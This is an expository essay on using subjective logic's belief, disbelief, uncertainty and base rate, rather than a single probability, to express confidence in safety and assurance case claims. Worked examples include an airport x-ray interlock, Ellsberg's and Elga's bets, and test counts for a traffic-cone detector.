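# Representing uncertainty about safety claims with belief, disbelief and uncertainty instead of a single probability

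## What an opinion about a safety claim consists of

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some stated property. When that property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Readers have to judge how far the evidence supports the case's top claim, and the familiar way to quantify that judgement is with a probability. Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang of the University of Oslo began developing in 1996, instead uses four numbers, which he calls an opinion. The assessor states how much the evidence supports the claim, how much it counts against the claim and how much it leaves undecided. The assessor also gives a base rate, which is the probability the claim would have before any evidence specific to it was considered.

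### A small assurance case

The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) explains that an assurance case "makes a case" for something about a product, process or system to readers who may be regulators, customers or the general public. For example, makers of certain medical devices have to present one when they seek approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

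*Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution* (Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2016) gives a deliberately small example about an x-ray backscatter machine of the kind found at airports. Its top claim is that no cause of overradiation (a dose above the standard amount) remains in the system. The argument addresses the causes the team has identified, which gives two subclaims: the software operates as intended, and the timer interlock, a safety cut-out, operates correctly. Results from formal verification (a mathematical check of the program against its specification) and testing support the software subclaim. Separate test results and a fault tree analysis, which traces how smaller failures could combine into the accident, support the interlock subclaim. The argument also includes, as context, the statement that the team has identified all the causes.

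Duan and colleagues draw this in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a popular graphical format. In GSN, a claim is a "goal", a piece of evidence is a "solution", an explanation of how a claim breaks down into subclaims is a "strategy", and a condition taken as true in the argument is an "assumption".

We can draw the tree and still not know whether to believe the claim at its top. In a workshop talk, *Representing Confidence in Assurance Case Evidence*, Duan and Heimdahl (2015) ask about their own example whether the test environment resembles the real one, whether the tool works, whether the oracles (the rules that decide whether a test has passed) are right, and whether somebody committed fraud. The airport machine raises a further doubt, because its argument covers only *identified* causes, and the tree has no branch for a cause nobody thought of. A reviewer who signs off on the case has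 settled on some level of confidence despite these doubts, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Real cases are also far larger than this one. In *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, Cyra and Górski (2011) say that such cases become too complex for non-experts to analyse, and call for a method of appraising an argument and communicating the result.

### Randomness and lack of knowledge

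A person can be unsure about something because it varies at random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because they do not know enough about it (epistemic uncertainty). *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates the difference with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance that the next roll shows a star is at least 1/6, because one face certainly has a star, and at most 4/6, because the three unseen faces might have stars too. If a single probability is needed, 1/3 is reasonable, because one of the three faces seen has a star.

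Turning the die over would remove the ignorance. If the three hidden faces were blank, all three answers would become 1/6, but the next roll would be as random as before.

A single probability can hide how much knowledge it is based on. *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2013), a draft textbook, compares a probability of 0.5 that a fair coin lands heads with a probability of 0.5 that there is life on a planet in a particular solar system. The probabilities are the same, but the first is based on solid knowledge of how coins behave and the second on almost nothing.

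Doubt about a safety claim comes mostly from lack of knowledge, as in the planet example. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standard in treating a claim as a true-or-false statement. The interlock's design either does its job or does not, and the assessor does not know which. Components do fail at random, but engineers can put that randomness inside the claim, as in an example that Hafver and colleagues credit to the assurance researchers Bloomfield and Rushby: "The failure probability is less than 10⁻³ per year." That claim is about chance but is still either true or false, and the opinion concerns how well the evidence supports it.

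### The four numbers

Jøsang's definitions, put in terms of an assessor and a claim, run as follows.

- **Belief (b)** is the share of the assessor's total weight that the evidence commits to the claim being true.
- **Disbelief (d)** is the share that the evidence commits to the claim being false.
- **Uncertainty (u)** is the share committed to neither side.
- **Base rate (a)** is the probability the assessor gives the claim before any evidence specific to it.

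Each lies between 0 and 1, and the first three account for all of the weight:

b + d + u = 1

The base rate is not part of this sum. Any two of b, d and u determine the third, so together with the base rate an opinion has three independent numbers, compared with one for a probability.

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty have narrower meanings here than in everyday use. Belief is the strength of the evidence in favour of a claim, so low belief does not imply high disbelief. For the half-seen die, one face is in favour of a star, two are against and three are unknown, which gives the triple (1/6, 2/6, 3/6). Belief in a star is 1/6, but disbelief is 2/6 rather than 5/6 because the unknown faces count as uncertainty. Uncertainty is also narrower than doubt. An assessor with belief 0.5 and disbelief 0.5 has good reason to doubt the claim, but u is zero because all the weight is assigned to either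 belief or disbelief.

An opinion also has an owner. Two reviewers can read the same test report and form different triples, or start from different base rates, which is partly why the logic is called subjective. Negating a claim swaps belief and disbelief, changes the base rate from a to 1 − a, and leaves u unchanged. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses negation when a monitored safety indicator breaches its limit, so that belief in the breach counts as disbelief in the claim that depends on the indicator.

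Sooner or later somebody will want one number. The formula for it, the projected probability, is

P = b + a·u

The probability of a claim is the belief in it plus a fraction a of the uncertainty, where a is the base rate. The rest of the uncertainty goes to the opposite claim. For the die, a base rate of 1/3 gives Lohn's estimate of 1/3, since 1/6 + 1/3 × 3/6 = 1/3. This assumes that the hidden faces have stars as often as the visible ones do. A base rate of 0.5 would give 5/12 from the same evidence. For true-or-false claims 0.5 is a common default, though the formula doesn't require it.

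### Working some opinions through

The table shows opinions about the subclaim that the timer interlock operates correctly, given four hypothetical states of the evidence. The figures are illustrative, and those in the last row come from an example in Jøsang's draft.

| Evidence about the interlock | b | d | u | a | P = b + a·u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None either way | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
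| Ample, evenly divided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |
| Ample, mostly favourable | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.9 |
| Partial, leaning against | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38 |

The first row is a vacuous opinion, which an assessor holds before seeing any evidence. Its projected probability equals the base rate. If the base rate were 0.9, the projected probability would also be 0.9 with no test results to support it, so readers also need u to judge whether a high projected probability is based on good evidence.

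When u is zero, as in the second and third rows, the base rate has no effect and P equals b. Such an opinion is formally the same as an ordinary probability. Jøsang calls it dogmatic because only an infinite amount of evidence would leave no uncertainty. Not everyone who quotes a probability is dogmatic in this sense, though. Jøsang grants that an ordinary probability includes no measure of how doubtful it is, and that a reader may assume there is some doubt.

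The first two rows both give 0.5. Duan and Heimdahl use this pair in their talk, calling (0, 0, 1) "full uncertainty" and (0.5, 0.5, 0) a "split opinion". A safety engineer would respond to them differently. The obvious response to the vacuous opinion is to test the interlock. With the split opinion, the interlock has already been tested and the results disagree, so somebody should find out why before ordering more of the same tests. A reader given only the 0.5 couldn't tell which response was appropriate. Jøsang (2016) makes a related complaint in *Subjective Logic*, the finished version of the textbook, that a probability of 0.5 means the claim and its opposite are exactly equally likely, which is "quite informative, and very different from ignorance".

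Jøsang also draws opinions as points in an equilateral triangle. The top corner is total uncertainty, the bottom left total disbelief and the bottom right total belief. A point's height gives its uncertainty, u. Along the bottom edge u is zero, so that edge is the ordinary probability scale, running from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. An opinion based on no evidence is at the top corner. As evidence comes in, the opinion generally moves down, and to the right if the evidence is favourable or to the left if it is not.

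The projected probability P can also be found geometrically. If a line is drawn from the top corner to the base rate on the bottom edge, a parallel line through the opinion's point meets that edge at P. With a base rate of 0.5 these lines are vertical, so the vacuous opinion at the top corner projects onto the midpoint, where the split opinion lies. The opinion in the table's last row lies three tenths of the way up, directly above 0.35. Its base rate is 0.6, so its line slants slightly to the right as it descends and meets the edge at 0.38.

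Whether a picture like this helps depends on the viewer. Duan and colleagues use it for expert reviewers, but acknowledge that earlier researchers judged a different display more intuitive for lay people.

### From belief functions to safety cases

The idea of leaving some weight uncommitted predates subjective logic and goes back to the statistician Arthur Dempster's model of upper and lower probabilities. Jøsang dates the model to 1960, while *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) dates it to 1967. Glenn Shafer turned Dempster's model into a general theory of evidence in 1976. Ordinary probability requires the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities to add up to one. Dempster-Shafer theory drops that requirement and lets an assessor put weight, called mass, on a *set* of possibilities without dividing it among the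 members.

Lohn illustrates the point with a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The testimony supports 0.8 belief in Mustard's guilt. The other 0.2 is the chance that the witness is unreliable, and an unreliable accusation isn't evidence of innocence, so that mass goes to the set {guilty, innocent} as a whole. Likewise, for a safety claim, mass on {true} is belief, mass on {false} is disbelief, and mass on {true, false} is uncertainty.

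*Uncertainty-aware quantum machine learning based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of such masses, in which weight on larger sets reflects missing information and weight spread over single outcomes reflects randomness. The randomness interpretation suits dice better than a claim about one interlock design, where weight on both belief and disbelief more naturally indicates conflicting evidence.

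Dempster-Shafer theory reports its verdict on a claim as an interval. The lower end is belief. The upper end is plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against:

plausibility = 1 − d = b + u

For the table's last row, the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.5, and its width is the uncertainty, 0.3. The interval for a vacuous opinion runs from 0 to 1, and when u is zero the interval is a single point. Lohn warns that the two ends may not bound the true probability when the figures come from combining sources that contradict each other.

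Jøsang came to this subject from computer security. As a doctoral student in 1996, Jøsang found no adequate formal way to represent trust, and so built one. Its main addition to belief functions was the base rate, a, which selects a single point in the interval, from the lower end at a = 0 to the upper end at a = 1. Belief-function theorists already used the pignistic probability to get a single number, dividing uncommitted mass equally among the possibilities. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (Jøsang, 2007) equates b + a·u with the pignistic probability when a is the claim's share of the possibilities, which is 0.5 for a true-or-false claim. Allowing other base rates matters when a claim concerns something rare. Subjective logic also converts between opinions and counts of favourable and unfavourable observations, so an opinion can be calculated directly from test results.

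Cyra and Górski introduced Dempster-Shafer functions and the triangle to the assessment of safety arguments in work published from 2008 onward. Their assessors choose phrases rather than numbers: one of four verdicts, from "acceptable" to "rejectable", and one of six levels of confidence, from "for sure" to "lack of confidence". These form a grid of 24 combinations. At the lowest level of confidence, the verdict makes no difference, because "acceptable, with lack of confidence" and "rejectable, with lack of confidence" both mean that there is no evidence. Cyra and Górski therefore merge those four points into one, which turns the grid into Jøsang's triangle, with lack of confidence at the top corner.

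*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) defines confidence in terms of belief theory but uses a Bayesian network, a standard tool of ordinary probability, to pass the values up the argument. *Representing Confidence in Assurance Case Evidence* (Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2015) proposes describing confidence with a beta distribution, a curve over possible probabilities that corresponds to a point in Jøsang's triangle. Herd and colleagues now attach an opinion to every claim, assumption and piece of evidence in a GSN diagram, and to the reasoning steps that join them.

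Hafver and colleagues object that readers cannot tell from a number how anyone arrived at it, and they allow a claim to be only true, false or uncertain. These three values correspond to the corners of the triangle and exclude the points between them.

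## Deciding whether a single probability is enough

An opinion's projected probability does not show how uncertain the opinion is. Risk analysts, philosophers and assurance engineers disagree about how much this matters. Some think a probability reported alone misleads the people who have to act on it, while others think ordinary probability, used carefully, can already do whatever the triple does.

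### Different opinions with the same probability

For the half-seen die, questions that sound alike have different answers: a star is about 1/3 likely, but only 1/6 certain on the evidence, and 4/6 plausible. Lohn argues that people who ask an expert for the probability of an AI catastrophe confuse these questions. The expert weighs the evidence on both sides and reports a probability that balances them, which will probably be higher than their certainty that the catastrophe will happen.

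Lohn applies this to a study in which a "concerned" group gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.25, while a group of "skeptics" gave it 0.001. The 0.25 could represent very different triples of belief, disbelief and uncertainty (b, d, u) about the claim that AI causes extinction, such as (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.001, 0.003, 0.996).

An expert whose triple is (0.25, 0.75, 0) reports no uncertainty, so belief, plausibility and probability are all 0.25. A policymaker could treat extinction as a gamble with known odds, and funding more research into those odds would achieve little. An expert whose triple is (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) has almost no evidence either way. The plausibility of extinction is then 0.997, although belief in it is only 0.001. The policymaker has mostly learned that the expert doesn't know, which is a reason to fund research, or precautions that make sense whatever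 the odds are. Lohn also considers (0.25, 0, 0.75), the triple of someone who says "probability" but means belief.

The second expert's 0.25 comes from Lohn's formula, which divides belief by the sum of belief and disbelief, so 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) = 0.25. Jøsang's projected probability, with a base rate of 0.5, gives 0.499 for the same triple. When u is above zero, the two formulas agree only if the base rate equals b / (b + d), which assumes that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportion as the evidence in hand. That assumption is reasonable for a die with half its faces showing, but here it divides 99.6% of the weight according to the other 0.4%. The general point still holds under Jøsang's formula, which gives 0.5 for both the vacuous opinion and the evenly split one.

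Lohn also shows that the two groups could differ 250-fold in probability and still have the same belief. In a hypothetical example, the skeptics might have belief, disbelief and uncertainty of (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5), and the concerned group (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998). They would then agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much is unknown. The reasons the actual groups gave suggest that they did differ in belief, since the concerned group pointed to more intelligent species having driven others extinct, and the skeptics to how slowly sweeping changes tend to happen. But nobody had asked them the questions that would settle this. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is that the risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

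### The knowledge behind the number

Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, makes a more general objection, writing that "probability has to be removed from the definition of risk". A probability doesn't show how good the knowledge behind it is, so two risks with equal probabilities can deserve quite different treatment. Aven proposes judging the strength of that knowledge separately. As Hafver and colleagues describe the criteria, knowledge is strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, experts broadly agree, there are enough reliable data, and people understand the phenomena well enough for their models to predict them.

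Hafver and colleagues adapt these criteria to assurance cases. They ask whether the evidence is consistent, whether its interpretation is uncontroversial, whether the source is trustworthy and whether the methods are sound. Their example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The top claim is that the tool finds cracks as well as a human expert who inspects the structure close up. Tests show clearly that the tool finds as many cracks as experts do in the same photographs. However, nobody has ruled out that experts would find more cracks on the structure itself than in photographs. A high probability based on the test results would hide this possibility, so Hafver and colleagues rate the top claim as uncertain.

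This argument counts against a single probability, but it doesn't quite support the triple. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty are numbers too, and Hafver and colleagues apply the complaint to every quantitative method. Suppose one assessor gives the interlock (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) after independent tests, and another gives the same triple after reading the manufacturer's brochure. The value of u shows how much weight each assessor left uncommitted, but not whether the evidence justified committing the rest. A triple therefore meets part of Aven's complaint, and the assessor still has to write down the reasons.

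### Would more testing help?

The most practical argument for the triple is that the uncertainty value, u, shows whether further evidence could change the verdict. Philosophers distinguish between the balance of evidence, or which way it points, and its weight, or how much of it there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) traces the idea to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who noted that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but that "something seems to have increased in either case". For example, a coin that has landed heads in half of a hundred tosses and a coin that nobody has tossed both have a probability of heads of about 0.5, but only the untossed coin is worth experimenting on.

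Bayesians, who represent all doubt with ordinary probabilities, have a good reply, which is to report a distribution over the coin's bias instead of a single figure. If every bias is equally likely initially, the probability of heads after s heads in n tosses is (s + 1) / (n + 2). For the untossed coin, one head moves the probability from 0.5 to 2/3. For the coin with 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head moves it from 0.5 to 52/103, or about 0.505. The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls this resistance to change resilience. It contains the information that u was supposed to add, so the complaint applies to the point estimate and not to probability theory. An opinion itself corresponds to a distribution of this kind, the Beta distribution.

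Carr (2019) defends a related position in philosophy. Carr argues that precise probabilities can serve the purposes for which others propose imprecise ones, as long as a person can also be unsure which probabilities the evidence supports.

A probability model can also show where more work would help most. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, model software testing with a Bayesian network, using figures they admit they "plucked from the air". In the model, a correct system passes its tests 98.5% of the time and a faulty one 33% of the time, partly because the test oracle is poor. A pass is therefore only about three times as likely from a correct system as from a faulty one. When they require assessors to have high confidence in the specification's testability before testing starts, the faulty system passes only 13% of the time, and a pass is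 more than seven times as likely from a correct system. A triple for the original claim might have shown that evidence was short, but not that the money should go on the specification rather than on more tests.

So a Bayesian's distribution, like the triple, can show whether more testing would help. Lohn reasonably objects that a distribution needs a shape, such as uniform or bell-shaped, which the evidence rarely justifies. Suppose an engineer knows only that a component fails somewhere between once a year and once every ten years. If the engineer spreads probability evenly over the time between failures, there is a 50% chance that this time exceeds five and a half years. If the engineer spreads it evenly over the yearly failure rate instead, the chance is only 9%. The philosopher Jake Chandler uses a puzzle like this to argue that no single distribution can represent suspended judgement,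 because being neutral about a quantity should also mean being neutral about its inverse.

Users of subjective logic must still make some similar choices, including a base rate and a rule for how fast evidence reduces u. But subjective logic gives them a short way to state how much evidence there is, which many readers will find easier to use than a curve.

### Ellsberg's bets

A distribution can show that evidence is thin, but a standard Bayesian still acts on its average. The economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem tests whether people choose this way. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble. The table gives the opinion that each bet will win, based on the known marbles.

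| Bet | Wins if the marble is | b | d | u | P with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| II | blue | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| III | not blue | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| IV | not red | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II, and also prefer bet IV to bet III. No single set of probabilities can justify both choices if the person only wants the best chance of winning. The first choice requires red to be more probable than blue. The second requires blue or yellow to be more probable than red or yellow, which means blue must be more probable than red.

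Projected probabilities don't justify the choices either. With a base rate of 0.5 for blue, the two bets in each pair have the same probability. A base rate below 0.5 favours I over II but also III over IV, and one above 0.5 reverses both preferences. Ranking the bets by belief alone reproduces people's choices, because belief is the share of the marbles certain to win. Projecting the triple to a single probability therefore removes information that a cautious person would use.

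Such caution may not be rational, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the pattern is robust in many experiments, but that some researchers find it rarer than people usually assume. It also cites the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who suggest that people choose as if whoever offers the bet may have rigged it. If so, they are using a rule of thumb that protects them from cheats, and precise probabilities can account for their choices.

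The philosopher James Joyce defends the cautious response, arguing that a rational person should not settle on a precise probability when the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous. He represents such a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, often compared to a committee whose members each hold precise probabilities consistent with the evidence. The members agree about a fair coin, but their probabilities for a coin of unknown bias cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The lowest and highest probabilities correspond roughly to belief and plausibility. The gap between them corresponds to u, and the philosopher Franz Huber reads such a gap as the degree to which the evidence supports neither a claim nor its negation. On that reading, someone who insists on a precise probability for everything is claiming that the evidence never leaves such a gap.

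### Elga's bets

A committee must eventually act, but its members may recommend different actions. Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* that there is no good way to resolve this disagreement. To show why imprecision should be taken seriously, Elga describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems natural to put the chance that the next object is toothpaste somewhere between 10% and 80%, which corresponds to an opinion with belief 0.1, disbelief 0.2 and uncertainty 0.7.

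Suppose someone is offered two bets on a claim with that interval, one right after the other, and knows from the start that both are coming. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, but either bet could be a bad one on its own. Bet A has an expected loss of $5 if the claim's probability is 80%, and bet B has an expected loss of $7.50 if it is 10%. Many rules for imprecise probabilities make a bet optional in this situation, so someone who follows them may refuse both bets and turn down a certain $5.

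One of the repairs Elga considers is to let refusing A narrow the interval, so that the person will then want B. But refusing a bet is no evidence about the claim, just as putting on a raincoat is no evidence of rain. Another is to require the person to plan ahead, or to judge the whole sequence of choices together. Elga objects that someone who cares only about money faces the same payoffs from B whether or not A came first, so it is hard to see why rationality should require different choices.

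Another repair is to bet according to the midpoint of the interval, here 45%. For a true-or-false claim, this is the same as using the projected probability with a base rate of 0.5. At 45%, bet A is worth $3.75 and bet B $1.25, so the person takes both. Any base rate would prevent the blunder, because the two expected gains always add up to $5 and at least one must be positive.

Elga objects that using the midpoint defeats the purpose of having an interval. If the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to make a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true worth exactly $45. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) describes a further problem, credited to the philosopher Sarah Moss: someone who follows the midpoint rule may bet in a way that matches no precise probabilities. For example, if there is no evidence about any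 of three rival possibilities, each has an interval from 0 to 1 and a midpoint of 0.5, so the midpoints add up to 1.5. Jøsang's projection avoids this because the base rates of rival possibilities must add up to 1.

The objection about vague evidence and exact prices does apply to the projected probability, but I think less forcefully than Elga's wording suggests.

An assessor who records belief, disbelief and uncertainty alongside the projected probability has an exact figure to use when they have to act, and can see how much of that figure came from the base rate.

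Defenders of imprecision have also answered Elga directly. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, was among those who pointed out that a rule of choosing the option with the best worst case rules out refusing both bets. Someone following this rule knows that if they refused A, they would refuse B too and end with nothing. If they accepted A, they would also accept B, because both bets together guarantee $5 while A alone could leave them with less. So they accept A. Elga conceded in 2012 that this rule escapes his argument, but noted that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, maintain that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also defend rules that merely permit refusing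 both bets.

New evidence can widen a probability interval. In a puzzle from the philosopher Roger White, an observer knows nothing about whether a statement is true. Someone who does know writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. Before the toss, the probability of heads is exactly 1/2. The coin then lands with the statement showing. It landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false, so the observer's interval for heads now runs from 0 to 1. Seeing the denial would have had the same effect. A wide interval therefore doesn't always mean that somebody has collected little evidence.

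Assessors are also harder to grade without a single probability. A scoring rule grades a forecast by comparing it with what happened, and a strictly proper one gives forecasters their best expected score only if they report what they think. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use the theorem that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. Lohn concedes that analysts have had more practice at estimating and calibrating probabilities than at estimating belief and plausibility.

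### Logic first, then doubts, then a number

Bloomfield and Rushby, writing as assurance engineers, begin with two disasters. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and the misunderstanding contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers were seriously worried about how the O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but management relied on numerical risk estimates that understated how much was unknown. A large uncertainty value u for the seals would have recorded that ignorance, but only if management had taken the figure from the engineers.

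In their own method, Assurance 2.0, assessors assign a probability last. They first check that the argument is logically sound, so that the top claim follows from true subclaims. They also search for defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. Someone must refute each defeater or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. Assessors then put a subjective probability on what remains. For the airport x-ray machine, they would have to deal with the possibility of an unidentified cause of overradiation before calculating a confidence figure.

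Bloomfield and Rushby object that Dempster-Shafer methods and Jøsang's triangle mix three assessments: whether the argument is sound, whether it survives challenge, and how strong it is. Suppose belief in the x-ray machine's top claim comes out at 0.6. The cause may be a flaw in the reasoning, an unexplained bad test result, or too few tests, and each needs a different repair. The triple records the bad result as disbelief and the shortage of tests as uncertainty, but it has no separate place for a flaw in the reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby find such methods plausible for judging how well evidence supports a claim, but a poor fit for the interior of the argument, where the steps are logical.

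If assessors follow this order, much of the need for a triple disappears. Nobody carries serious counter-evidence into the final calculation, so disbelief is close to zero, and once belief is fixed the uncertainty is whatever remains. The resulting confidence figure can then go straight into a risk estimate:

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

P(ok) is the probability that the assurance argument is correct, and the two R terms on the right are the risks if it is correct and if it is wrong. For example, a system might have a yearly accident probability of 1 in 100,000 if the argument is correct and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. With 95% confidence in the argument, the overall accident probability is about 1 in 2,000 per year, nearly all of it from the chance that the argument is wrong.

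The approach works only if people can resolve the objections. When they can't, Bloomfield and Rushby would pause the assessment. That is sensible advice for a manufacturer who can run another test, but less useful to a policymaker who has to respond to AI risk this year while experts still disagree about the basic case.

### A test for the assessor

Whether a single probability is enough depends on the opinion and how the number will be used. An assessor can start by comparing the probability the decision requires with b and b + u, the lowest and highest projected probabilities that any base rate could give. The table shows this comparison for four hypothetical opinions about the timer interlock, assuming that approval needs a probability of at least 0.9.

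| Opinion (b, d, u) | P with a = 0.5 | Range of P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.01, 0.04) | 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.99 | Approve, whatever the base rate |
| (0.85, 0.01, 0.14) | 0.92 | 0.85 to 0.99 | Depends on the base rate |
| (0.92, 0.08, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 | Approve, but some evidence is against |
| (0.40, 0.55, 0.05) | 0.425 | 0.40 to 0.45 | Reject, whatever the base rate |

For (0.85, 0.01, 0.14), the interlock passes only if the base rate is at least 0.36. Someone who thinks that only one new interlock in three works correctly would reject it on the same evidence. Reporting only 0.92 is therefore misleading, because a reader will think the interlock has passed. If the assessor has good grounds for a narrower range of base rates, only that range needs to be checked.

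The assessor should then ask whether anyone will do more than approve or reject. The opinions (0.85, 0.01, 0.14) and (0.92, 0.08, 0) have the same projected probability but, like the vacuous and split opinions, call for different investigations. Someone who will later add evidence also needs to know how far it should move the figure. A single probability is enough when the verdict is the same across the whole range and nobody will use the figure to direct or update an investigation. A component with a long failure record and a simple pass mark will often meet both conditions. The concerned group's 0.25 for extinction meets neither if it comes from the opinion (0.001, 0.003, 0.996). The range then runs from 0.001 to 0.997 and includes almost any level at which a government might act.

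## Turning evidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty

An assessor can assign values to belief, disbelief and uncertainty by counting test results, asking experts, or working through a list of doubts. If the source of the evidence is doubtful, the assessor can then apply trust discounting, which moves some of the belief and disbelief into uncertainty.

### Counting observations

Suppose r observations favour a claim and s observations count against it. Subjective logic adds a constant W, the prior weight, to make a total N = r + s + W. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty are the three parts as shares of that total:

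b = r / N, d = s / N, u = W / N

With no observations, u is 1 and the opinion is vacuous. Uncertainty falls to one half after W observations and keeps shrinking with more. For a true-or-false claim, W is usually 2, so ten tests leave u at about 0.17 and a hundred leave it at 0.02. A more cautious assessor might set W at 10, and the same hundred tests would leave u at 0.09.

The same counts also define a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over every success rate from 0 to 1. Its two parameters are

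α = r + aW and β = s + (1 − a)W

The mean of the Beta distribution, α / (α + β), equals the projected probability b + a·u. In Jøsang's tutorial example, two favourable observations, one unfavourable observation and a base rate of 0.9 give (2 + 1.8) / 5 = 0.76. With a base rate of 0.5 and W = 2, the distribution is flat before any observations, and its mean is (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), the rule that gave 2/3 for a coin after one toss.

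Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014), in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, criticise this link between opinions and Beta distributions. Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty Evidence-Based Subjective Logic*, justify the count formulas more simply, without the Beta distribution. They require that belief and disbelief stand in the same ratio as the evidence for and against, that the three numbers add up to one, that u equals 1 when there is no evidence, and that u approaches zero as evidence grows without limit. The formulas meet all four requirements for any positive W. A formula in which uncertainty shrank more slowly, with the square root of the evidence, would also meet them, so the exact form is partly a convention.

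The conversion also works backwards, since r = W·b/u and s = W·d/u. Any triple with nonzero uncertainty therefore corresponds to a number of observations, which is a useful check on triples that didn't come from counting.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* applies the formulas to a detector of traffic cones, which is meant to help a car recognise motorway roadworks. In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Its recall, the share of real cones that it found, was therefore 95.66%, and the triple is

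(2334/2442, 106/2442, 2/2442) ≈ (0.956, 0.043, 0.001)

The uncertainty is tiny because there are so many observations. The researchers then increase it manually because the counts don't measure the quality of the test images. The formulas also assume that each observation adds new information. Ten video frames of the same cone provide little more evidence than one, but someone who counts frames will enter them as ten observations.

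### A success rate is not belief in a claim

These formulas are easy to misuse. The triple (0.956, 0.043, 0.001) describes how often the detector finds a cone. A safety claim is usually a different statement, such as that the detector finds at least 99% of cones. Given the counts, that claim is almost certainly false, even though b is 0.956.

The same problem arises when every test passes. After 100 passes and no failures, the projected probability of passing the next test is 101/102, or 0.99. Now take the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. If every failure rate was equally likely at the start, the probability of this claim after the tests is

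1 − 0.99¹⁰¹ ≈ 0.64

An assessor who reported 0.99 for the claim would badly overstate the case. The table compares the two figures for several sets of results, with W = 2 and a base rate of 0.5 for passing a test. The last row is for the cone detector, with each cone treated as a test.

| Passes | Failures | (b, d, u) | Probability of passing the next test | Probability that the failure rate is below 1% |
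|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | (0.83, 0, 0.17) | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0 | (0.98, 0, 0.02) | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 298 | 0 | (0.993, 0, 0.007) | 0.997 | 0.95 |
| 2,334 | 106 | (0.956, 0.043, 0.001) | 0.956 | practically 0 |

It takes 298 clean tests to reach 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Stricter claims need far more tests. For example, 100 clean tests give a probability of only about 0.10 that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

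Published examples don't always distinguish a claim about the next case from a broader claim. In *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024) consider the claim that a classifier correctly recognises each image of a roadworks sign. The classifier recognised 500 and missed 10, which gives (0.977, 0.020, 0.004), and they apply this triple directly to the claim. Read literally, the claim is false, because the classifier missed ten signs. The triple suits the more modest claim that the classifier will recognise the next sign. They also report 0.964 as the lower end of a 95% interval for the recall. This figure supports a claim about a rate, because the true recall has a 97.5% probability of being above it.

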